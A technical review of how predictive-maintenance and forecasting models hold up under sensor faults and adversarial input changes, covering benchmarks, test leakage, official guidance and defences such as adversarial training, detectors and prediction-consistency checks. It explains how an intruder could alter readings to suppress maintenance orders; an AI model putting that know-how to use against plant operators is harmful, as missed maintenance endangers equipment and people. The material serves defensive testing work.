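Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, tested nine types of model on six real datasets, including one from the SWaT water-treatment plant. Each model forecast 30 time steps from the previous 90. The researchers disturbed the readings from 10% of the sensors in ten ways, such as adding an offset or noise, freezing a reading, removing a stretch of data or changing the sampling rate. For each disturbance, they divided the model's error on clean data by its error on disturbed data and averaged this ratio over all severities. The robustness score is the product of these averages, so a model scores 1 if no disturbance makes its forecasts worse.

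| Model | Mean squared error on clean data | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear, a linear model | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Transformer | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The robustness score measures how much a model's error grows relative to its error on clean data, so a model with a higher score can still be less accurate when sensors fail. Of the nine models, DLinear was the most accurate on clean data but had the lowest robustness score, and the LSTM had the highest. If all ten disturbances did equal harm, DLinear's score of 0.28 would mean an average ratio of clean to disturbed error of 0.88, so each disturbance would raise its error by about 14%, to 0.30. The LSTM's error would rise by only 5%, but to 0.52, so its higher score does not make it the better choice. This calculation is rough because the scores varied widely between data sets.

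*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports relative and absolute error separately. It tests seven models on air-quality, wind-turbine, electricity-transformer and road-traffic data, applying eight types of fault one at a time. At full severity, a sensor drifts by 0.75 standard deviations, a spike reaches 7.5 standard deviations, or half the window is missing. Most of the fault types affect up to half the sensors. The paper then examines each model's error under the fault that harmed it most.

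The most accurate model on clean data was often not the most accurate under faults. On the wind turbine data, two models slightly outperformed a GRU when the data was clean, but the GRU had the lowest error under its worst fault. On road traffic, the transformer PatchTST had a clean error of 0.45, against 0.58 for the convolutional network ModernTCN, but ModernTCN had the lower error under its worst fault. Noise generally did the most harm on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, while missing or frozen readings did the most on the other two datasets. On clean data, the foundation model Chronos-2 forecast the turbine's power less accurately than a baseline that repeats the last value.

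Ordinary faults can do more harm than a deliberate attack because they are often much larger. The benchmark's largest drift is 0.75, which is 25 times HERO's limit of 0.03. In the linear model with 420 weights, the worst attack within HERO's limit moves the estimate by 12.6 cycles. A drift of 0.75 in a single sensor moves it by 22.5 cycles if that sensor's weights all have the same sign, and by about 4 cycles if their signs are random.

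Windmann and colleagues warn that the benchmark's scores do not estimate how often faults occur and cannot certify safety. An operator has to get those frequencies from the plant's own fault records. If a voltmeter is badly out of calibration for 1% of operating hours, and 30% of the predictions made in those hours are off by more than the tolerance, this fault adds 0.3 percentage points to the model's failure rate.

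The 2026 benchmark also leaves out changes in the process itself, such as a heavier load. Testing a model under such changes requires records from those conditions or a simulator that models wear.

### When an error changes the maintenance order

In *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*, Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025) argue that researchers have concentrated on accuracy, although predictions are useful only for the decisions that follow. Suppose an operator orders maintenance when the predicted remaining life falls below 25 cycles. Each of the four changes below shifts the prediction by 15 cycles, but only two affect whether the operator orders maintenance.

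| Estimate before | Estimate after | Effect on maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | None |
| 100 | 115 | None |
| 30 | 15 | An order goes out early |
| 20 | 35 | The order does not go out |

Asymmetric scores capture only part of this difference. The usual turbofan score accounts for the direction of an error but not for the maintenance threshold. If the estimates were correct before the change, it adds 3.5 points both for raising an estimate from 100 to 115 and for raising one from 20 to 35, and it adds 2.2 points for each of the two reductions.

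A tester can look for suppressed orders directly. Among windows with a true remaining life below 25 cycles, the search looks for a valid change δ with

f(x) < 25 ≤ f(x + δ).

If the largest possible shift is 12.6 cycles, only windows with estimates between 12.4 and 25 are at risk. An estimate of 5 could rise to 17.6, but that is still below 25, so the order would go out.

A single altered window may also do little harm. The model makes a new estimate every cycle, so if the next one is back below 25, the order goes out one flight late. An engine with 20 cycles left would stay in service until it failed only if the estimate stayed at or above 25 for 20 windows in a row. If each window independently had a 10% chance of suppressing the order, the probability that all 20 would do so is one in 10²⁰. But a drifting sensor affects all 20 windows in much the same way, so the probability could be close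 to 10%.

The risk also depends on the operator's rule. To avoid false alarms, some operators might wait for three low estimates in a row. An intruder could then block the order by raising one estimate in every three.

Salinas-Camus and colleagues consider uncertainty crucial for these decisions, yet many of the machine-learning studies they reviewed do not quantify it. An estimate of 30 cycles supports waiting if the margin of error is 2 cycles, but not if it is 15. A tester should therefore check whether an altered input also makes the model's uncertainty range too narrow.

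### Checking predictions on machines that never fail

Operators usually replace parts before they fail, so they seldom learn how long the parts would have lasted. In *Evaluation of Remaining Useful Life Prediction Algorithms*, Roychoudhury, Sheth and Wassar propose using the machine's present condition to check past forecasts. Suppose the pressure drop across a filter has just reached 1.4 bar. The evaluator looks up the model's forecast from 30 days ago of how long this would take. With a tolerance of 20%, any forecast from 24 to 36 days is acceptable. The method combines the results for many past forecasts into one score, optionally giving more weight to recent ones. The researchers tried it on filters, oil heaters, gas-separation membranes and electrical bushings.

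The percentage tolerance, which comes from an older measure called α–λ accuracy, suits maintenance better than a fixed number of cycles. If the true values are 100 and 20 cycles, estimates of 85 and 35 are both off by 15 cycles, but only the first is within 20% of the true value.

Roychoudhury and colleagues assume that wear moves the reading in one direction, that the way the machine degrades does not change, and that the sensors are reliable. The fuel-cell stack violates the first assumption because its voltage rose again after each pause. An engine that wears faster towards the end violates the second, so accurate forecasts in mid-life are weak evidence of accuracy in its last cycles. A drifting sensor violates the third and is the hardest to notice, because its false readings affect both the forecast and the value the evaluator checks it against. An intruder who alters the readings could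 corrupt the check in the same way, so the operator needs a separate measurement, such as an inspection.

### Leakage in the clean baseline

A claim that an attack multiplied the error by ten depends on the error before the attack. That error may be lower than it would be on new data if nearly identical windows appear in both the training and the test data, a problem called leakage.

Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, measured how the split between training and test data affects accuracy on a NASA record of bearings that ran until one failed. Their network had to identify the stage of wear from windows of 30 time steps. When they split overlapping windows at random between training and testing, it was right 99.9% of the time. When they first cut the record into separate chunks and assigned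 each whole chunk to either training or testing, the average accuracy was 30%, about what guessing would achieve. The small data set may explain part of this poor result, as may the labels, which divide the record by time rather than by measured damage.

Leakage can greatly exaggerate the effect of an attack. Suppose a turbofan model has a typical error of 2 cycles on leaked test windows and 12 on new engines, and an attack raises both to 20. The error grows tenfold on the leaked windows but only by a factor of 1.7 on the new engines. On new engines, the model is less accurate before the attack, and the attack adds 8 cycles of error rather than 18.

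Cutting data into chunks prevents windows from overlapping but does not necessarily keep data from different machines separate. Shamim and colleagues also applied their method to the 100 training engines of FD001, where the network identified the stage of wear 84% of the time. The published window counts exactly match a table of all 20,631 rows cut end to end into 137 chunks, ignoring the boundaries between engines. If the data were cut this way, some windows combine the end of one engine's life with the start of another's, and parts of the same engine's record can be in both training and test data. Assigning each engine's whole record to either the training or the test data would avoid both problems.

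The fuel-cell test avoids the random-split problem because all its training data come from before the test period. But the training and test data come from the same stack, so the clean error may still be lower than it would be on a new stack.

### What official guidance asks of operators

The most relevant official guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. The voluntary guidance recommends that operators first test AI systems away from the live plant, log their inputs and outputs, include adversarial inputs in threat models, and set thresholds at which the plant goes back to a system without AI. It also advises that large language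 models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, a warning that is relevant to any plant that lets software agents issue work orders.

CISA also tells operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose 10 of 1,000 engines need maintenance, and a model identifies all 10 but also flags 2% of the healthy ones. It then produces about 30 maintenance orders, about 20 of which are unnecessary.

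The guidance does not set a minimum robustness or describe how to search for adversarial inputs. Its worked example is a model that should detect generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and reduce maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk it lists for a wrong prediction is that the operator replaces equipment too early. It does not mention late predictions, which could let the generator fail in service.

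More detailed advice may come from a planned NIST profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline in *Concept Note*.

### Intruders do not sample at random

Failure rates from past operation are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose a combination of changes that noise would almost never produce. In August 2026, US agencies warned that intruders were using AI-written scripts against Siemens industrial controllers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, the intruders were reading the controllers' memory to learn about their targets and prepare for later changes. Someone with that access could study a plant's sensor data and then alter it, although the warning was not about prognostic models.

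National-security systems face a stricter standard. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the National Security Agency wants the owners of these systems to assume that an intruder may already be inside the network. On that assumption, the tester should look for the worst error an intruder could cause with realistic access, even if the input that causes it is rare in normal operation.

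There are also good reasons to test common conditions first. Sensor drift and lost network data are common, while no published case shows an intruder deceiving a failure-prediction model in service. An intruder who can rewrite a controller's memory can damage the machine directly, without waiting weeks for missed maintenance to damage it. Finally, a fault tree requires a failure rate, which a worst-case search does not provide.

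Whether attacks or ordinary faults cause more missed orders depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose ordinary faults suppress a necessary order for 1 engine in 1,000, and an attack on the model succeeds 80% of the time. If intruders target 1 engine in 10,000, attacks cause 0.08 missed orders per 1,000 engines, compared with 1 from ordinary faults. If they target 1 in 100, attacks cause 8. Testing the model can measure the 80% success rate, but security specialists have to estimate how often intruders will try, and they have few past cases to work from.

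## Repairing and guarding models with the failures found

A tester can retrain the model on the harmful inputs found, so that it makes smaller errors on similar inputs. An operator can instead leave the model as it is and check its inputs or predictions. Hu and colleagues never retrained their fuel-cell model, so the evidence on these defences comes from other data, mainly images, simulated engines and hard disks.

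### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce its average error on the recorded windows. Adversarial training instead reduces the average error on the worst altered version of each window. For an RUL model, the aim is

min_θ (1/N) Σ_i max_{δ ∈ S_i} ( f_θ(x_i + δ) − y_i )².

Here x_i is one of N training windows, y_i is its true remaining life, and S_i is the set of valid changes to it. The inner maximum is the tester's search for a harmful change, and the outer minimum is the training. Each update of θ can change which δ does the most harm, so the two steps have to alternate:

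1. Search around the training windows for changes that harm the current model.
2. Label each altered window with the true remaining life of the original.
3. Retrain the model on the original and altered windows together.
4. Run a fresh search against the retrained model, using windows from machines that played no part in the training.

The loop ends when the errors found by the fresh search stop getting smaller, or when the error on clean data exceeds what the operator can accept. Step 4 uses a fresh search because a model can learn to handle the old altered windows and still fail on slightly different ones.

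Retraining usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on clean data. The linear model with 420 weights of +1 or −1 can be used to show why. Its worst error is its clean error plus ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With a clean error of 5 cycles and ε at 0.03, that is 5 + 12.6 = 17.6 cycles. Halving every weight reduces the second term to 6.3 cycles, but the model then responds too weakly to real wear, and its clean error might rise to 8 cycles. Its worst error would then be 8 + 6.3 = 14.3 cycles. Adversarial training favours this second model because its worst error is lower, although the first is more accurate on clean data.

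The inner search takes many queries. The 100 training engines in FD001 yield 17,731 windows of 30 cycles, so a HERO search of 30,000 queries around each would take about 530 million queries for one pass through the data. For training, researchers therefore use gradient attacks, which take one gradient calculation per step but require white-box access. A plant that buys its predictions from a supplier cannot retrain the model and can only send the supplier the windows on which it failed.

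### When the old label still applies

When a test input that caused a wrong prediction is added to the training data, keeping its original label is correct if only the sensor reading is wrong. If the machine itself has changed, training on the old label teaches the model to ignore real wear, so the new label has to come from a simulator.

A label can also be correct but impossible for the model to learn. If one temperature sensor drifts a long way, the engine's other 13 sensors still show its condition, and the model can learn to rely on them. If all 14 can shift together, a healthy engine's altered window may look just like a worn engine's real one. For example, if the readings change by 3 standard deviations over the last 125 cycles of life, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations is equivalent to about one cycle of wear, and a shift of 0.3 is equivalent to 12.5 cycles. With even larger limits,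 the model receives nearly identical windows with very different labels, and its best prediction is a value in between.

Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with images. HDA keeps every change smaller than the gap between classes, so the original label stays correct. Two rival methods, which use a generative model to create or screen images, changed images by 7 to 28 times that limit, and one image of a 7 came to look like a 1.

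### Retrained image classifiers

Huang and colleagues retrained classifiers on up to 50,000 adversarial examples, generated by HDA for some models and by PGD for others. They then measured each model's accuracy on ordinary test images and on 10,000 held-out adversarial examples. For handwritten digits, retraining on 50,000 HDA examples gave 98.2% accuracy on ordinary images and 99.1% on adversarial ones. Accuracy was lower for photographs of house numbers.

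| Examples used for retraining | HDA: ordinary images | HDA: adversarial examples | PGD: ordinary images | PGD: adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93.9% | 51.2% | 93.3% | 46.4% |
| 5,000 | 88.7% | 86.9% | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| 50,000 | 80.6% | 91.3% | 63.8% | 70.1% |

More examples made the house-number models more robust up to a point, but accuracy on ordinary images fell steeply. Increasing the number of PGD examples from 5,000 to 50,000 made the model worse on both measures. HDA's examples did less damage, probably because they are closer to the real images and so require smaller adjustments to the model.

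The comparison favours HDA because the 10,000 adversarial examples are the kind HDA looks for. They also came from attacks on the original models, so the results show how well retraining corrected old failures, but not how many new ones a search of the retrained models would find.

Another of their experiments did use a fresh search, on models that had gone through standard adversarial training. PGD, starting from random seeds, succeeded on 1.4% of the digits and 51% of the house numbers, while HDA, starting from seeds it had selected as fragile, succeeded on 37% and 96%. An owner who tested the digit model only with PGD would have thought that adversarial training had almost solved the problem.

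### Retrained turbofan models

*RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) extends Mode and Hoque's experiments on the engine dataset FD001. The researchers attacked four networks with the single-step method, the iterative method, and PGD with and without random restarts, then retrained the networks on the altered windows. They also tried a variant called "approximate" adversarial training, which averages the gradient over all batches of altered windows and replaces the network's weights with values from fitted quadratic curves.

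With ε at 0.3, the iterative attack raised the CNN's error from 7.92 to 31.23 cycles. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the error under attack to 8.46 cycles, and the approximate variant reduced it to 8.29. Error on clean data rose slightly, by 3.5% to 4.3% with ordinary adversarial training and by 2.0% to 3.4% with the variant.

Kundu and colleagues describe the variant as 11 times more robust than ordinary adversarial training, but they appear to have got that number by subtracting a 43-fold improvement from a 54-fold one. The error that the attack added fell only from 0.54 to 0.37 cycles.

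Some of the results are implausibly good. The researchers also attacked the retrained GRU with ε at 1.3, although their sensor readings appear to run from 0 to 1. At that ε, an attacker could set every reading in every window to 0.5, so the model would receive the same input for every engine and return the same estimate. If the engines' true remaining lives were spread evenly from 10 to 130 cycles, even the best single estimate would have a typical error of about 35 cycles, but the reported errors are between 5.65 and 9.21.

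The lowest of these errors, from the single-step attack on the approximately trained GRU, is below that model's clean error of 5.90. An effective attack would not reduce the error, since an attacker can always leave the window unchanged. The attacks in the test were therefore far from the worst possible, and the small errors are weak evidence that the retrained models are robust.

The tests used the same four attacks as the training, and the paper does not make clear whether the researchers recomputed the attacks for the retrained networks. They argue that an attacker may not know about the approximated weights, but a query-based search would not require that knowledge, because it uses the deployed model's outputs.

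Kundu and colleagues tested transferred attacks only on models without a defence, so it is unknown whether retraining also protects against attacks made with a substitute model. With the strongest method, windows altered to mislead the CNN raised the GRU's error to 40.11 cycles, almost the same as the 40.56 cycles from a direct attack. A direct iterative attack raised the GRU's error to 25.79 cycles, which supports the lower reading of Mode and Hoque's percentages.

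### Using a detector to choose the model

*DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) keeps both the original model and the retrained one. A detector sends suspicious inputs to the retrained model and the rest to the original, which is more accurate on clean data.

The detector calculates 37 features from recent readings, including averages, measures of irregularity and the output of an autoencoder. It flags a new point as suspicious if the training data are much sparser around it than around its neighbours. Its F₂ score averaged 89% across the four C-MAPSS subsets, with 100% on the simplest and 80% on the hardest. F₂ combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to attacks caught.

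Gungor and colleagues retrained models after adding altered windows equal to 1% of the training data, which they made using single-step attacks with ε at 0.1. Retraining cut the error by 40% on average when all the test inputs were altered, but the retrained models were clearly worse than the originals on clean data.

When 1% to 20% of the inputs were altered, the full system's average error was 21% to 49% lower than that of the original model alone and 15% to 37% lower than that of the retrained model alone, depending on the subset and the attack. At least 80% of the inputs were clean, so much of the advantage over the retrained model probably comes from avoiding that model's weakness on clean data.

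False alarms send some clean inputs to the retrained model, which is less accurate on them. Suppose the original model has a typical error of 12 cycles on clean data, the retrained one has 18, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs. The combined error is √(0.95 × 12² + 0.05 × 18²), or about 12.4 cycles, only slightly more than the original model's error.

Gungor and colleagues built the attacks against the original networks, so the attacks were not designed to mislead the retrained model or avoid the detector. They also altered inputs at random points in otherwise clean data, where a sudden change may be easier to notice than a long run of consistent false readings. The published detection scores are the best from several settings, so a plant that has to choose a setting in advance should expect lower scores.

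Their experiments also suggest that a substitute doesn't need the target's training data. On the second C-MAPSS subset, attacks from a CNN trained on that subset raised the target networks' average error to 46.7 cycles, while attacks from a CNN trained on the first subset raised it to 79.9. Keeping the training records secret may therefore offer little protection, although both subsets come from the same simulator.

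### Randomly removing readings

Another defence disrupts the altered input without changing the trained model. *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning* (Zhou, Canady and colleagues, PHM Society conference, 2020) describes a system that randomly sets some readings to zero, uses an autoencoder to fill them in, and then predicts remaining life. It does this ten times and averages five of the predictions, using the lowest five if attacks on the model tend to raise its estimates.

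In the "structured" version, the chance of removing a reading depends on how closely its sensor correlates with others in the same part of the engine. The reasoning is that an attack is likely to push correlated sensors in the same direction, so removing some of their readings breaks up the pattern.

Zhou and colleagues used PGD to test an LSTM on FD001. The table gives the mean absolute error in cycles under attacks meant to raise the estimate, with ε as a fraction of each sensor's range. The base rate of removal was 40%.

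| Model | No attack | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.4 | 45.9 | 75.3 |
| Random removal | 18.4 | 37.6 | 59.7 |
| Structured removal | 19.1 | 20.3 | 50.1 |
| Trained with random noise | 16.6 | 74.1 | 127.9 |
| Trained with noise, structured removal | 20.7 | 22.6 | 36.4 |

Structured removal almost eliminated the effect of the smaller attack, but it raised the error on clean data by over 40%. Training with random noise made the model much easier to mislead unless it also had a removal step, so learning to tolerate noise does not necessarily teach a model to resist an attack.

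The benefit was clearer for a classifier that predicted whether an engine had 15 cycles or fewer left. Its accuracy was 94.6% on clean data and 2.2% under the strongest attack. With noise training and structured removal, its accuracy was 86.0% on clean data and 67.7% under that attack.

Zhou and colleagues state that the attacker knew both the predictor and the defence, but they do not describe an attack that accounts for the random removal. An attacker could do this by averaging the gradient over many random removals and looking for a change that works for most of them.

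### When retraining improves clean accuracy

At the same society's 2024 conference, Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, reported a defense that did not reduce accuracy on clean data. They used daily hard-disk records from the storage company Backblaze to predict how many days each disk had left. The model's typical error was 0.07 days on clean data and 0.36 days under the strongest iterative attack. After they added copies of the records altered at five values of ε and retrained the model, its error fell to 0.013 days on both clean and attacked data, at every value of ε.

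An error that does not change with the strength of the attack suggests that the model has stopped using the readings. That may be possible in this task, because the data covered the last five days of each disk's life and the model returned a number for each day. If every window covered exactly those five days, the correct answer would always be the same countdown, and a model could learn it without using the readings. The retraining set was also six times as large as the original, so the extra training could have improved the model even without the attacks.

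The results on household electricity data from the same experiments are more convincing. Retraining on iterative attacks raised the error on clean data by 5%, from 0.076 to 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the strongest attack, the error fell from 0.458 to 0.107. Krishan and colleagues used the same two gradient methods for training and testing, so they did not test this model on a new kind of attack either.

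They also tried disturbing the gradients inside the network during training. This helped in most cases. But against the weakest single-step attack on the disk data, the resulting models had errors of 0.125 and 0.142 days, no better than the undefended model's 0.124.

### Choosing a more resilient model

An owner with several trained models can choose the one that best withstands attack. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice for time-series classifiers. The system first records how 14 kinds of network perform on a collection of datasets, both clean and under seven attacks. When new data arrive, it checks for signs of an attack, estimates the attack's general type and finds the most similar dataset in the collection. It then trains and tests only the three networks that did best on that dataset.

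Kocal and colleagues report that this cuts computation by 78% on average and that the chosen model comes within about 2% of the best of all 14. The saving is roughly what one would expect, since training three networks instead of 14 would save about 79%.

The system detects attacks by checking the signal for unusual frequencies and short disturbances. It flagged 40 of 42 fully attacked datasets. The two it missed were attacked with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that will flip a label. It also wrongly flagged one of the six clean datasets. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and a slow drift might leave few of the signs it checks for.

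The six datasets contain human movements, such as gestures and cricket signals, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on machines. The similarity step could be a weakness because two bearings can produce similar vibrations while the models that monitor them depend on different frequencies. A plant with only a few candidate models could skip this step and attack each one on its own records.

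### Checking the predicted life

An operator who cannot retrain the model can still check whether its successive predictions are consistent with each other. Unless the equipment is repaired, its remaining life should fall by about one cycle with every cycle of use, so the predicted failure cycle (the current cycle plus the estimated remaining life) should stay about the same. If the model estimates 40 remaining cycles at cycle 150 and 70 at cycle 160, the predicted failure has moved from cycle 190 to cycle 230, and at least one of the estimates is suspect.

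This check needs only the model's outputs and takes no extra queries. It can catch altered windows that pass every consistency check on the sensor readings. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar et al., 2026) found that a check of this kind reduces but does not remove the effect of altered sensor data.

Even a good predictor is noisy, so the operator has to allow for some movement in the predicted failure time. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 cycles, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or about 11 cycles. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off when the predicted failure time moves by more than about 34 cycles. It would catch the jump from 40 to 70, which is 40 cycles above the expected 30, but miss a jump from 40 to 60, which is 30 cycles above and could also delay maintenance.

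A lower threshold catches more but causes more false alarms. Even at three standard deviations, random errors would push the predicted failure later than the threshold allows about once in 740 checks, or once for every four engines if each has 200 checks. But overlapping windows make successive errors similar, so operators should set the threshold from the model's past predictions on machines with reliable sensors.

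The usual cap of 125 cycles on remaining life keeps the check from catching some attacks. A healthy engine's estimate stays near the cap for many cycles, and its predicted failure date becomes one cycle later with each new estimate. The check has to allow this, so an attack that holds the estimate at the cap looks the same as good health. In one of Kundu and colleagues' examples, the GRU's estimate for an engine under attack stayed almost constant until cycle 145 before it began to fall. That would be normal for a long-lived engine, because the training engines in FD001 lasted from 128 to 362 cycles, and the estimate for the longest-lived one would stay at the cap until cycle 237.

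An attack that begins before the first check is also hard to catch, because the check detects a change in the error and a constant error does not produce one. In the same example, the CNN's estimates under attack were far from the true values but followed the normal downward trend.

Slow drift is similar. If a drifting sensor makes the estimate fall by only half a cycle for each cycle the engine runs, the estimate is 5 cycles too high after 10 cycles, which is well within the noise. A check that compares estimates 10 cycles apart will therefore never detect the drift, even though the error passes 34 cycles after 68 cycles. Comparing with much older estimates helps, but those are often less accurate because the engine showed fewer signs of wear at the time.

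Maintenance can extend a machine's life, so the check needs the repair log and must restart after each relevant repair. Some machines also recover without repair, as the fuel-cell stack did after its pauses. A lighter load can also slow wear and raise the true remaining life.

When the alarm goes off, the operator can decide which estimate to believe by inspecting the engine or taking a measurement from a separate sensor. This is safer than ignoring the new estimate and counting down from the old one, because the old one may be wrong. For example, if a single faulty reading lowers an estimate from 60 to 15, a rule that never lets the estimate rise would keep the error and send a sound engine for maintenance.

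### Attacking the repaired system

Any test of these defences has to include the whole system the operator will use. If a candidate sets off a detector or an output check, the search should reject it or lower its score. For the check on predicted life, the search should look across successive windows for changes that raise the estimate slowly enough to stay below the threshold. With random removal, one query is not enough to score a candidate. Averaging 20 queries per candidate would increase a HERO search from 30,000 queries to 600,000.

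A few checks can show whether the search is too weak. The search should include the unaltered window among its candidates, so that the largest error it finds is never below the clean error. That largest error should not fall as ε increases, because every change allowed under a smaller limit is also allowed under a larger one. If a black-box search finds larger errors than a gradient attack, the defence may only have made the gradients less useful. The tester should also attack the original model with the same number of queries, because a low error after retraining is weak evidence of a repair if the same search would have found no failures before retraining.
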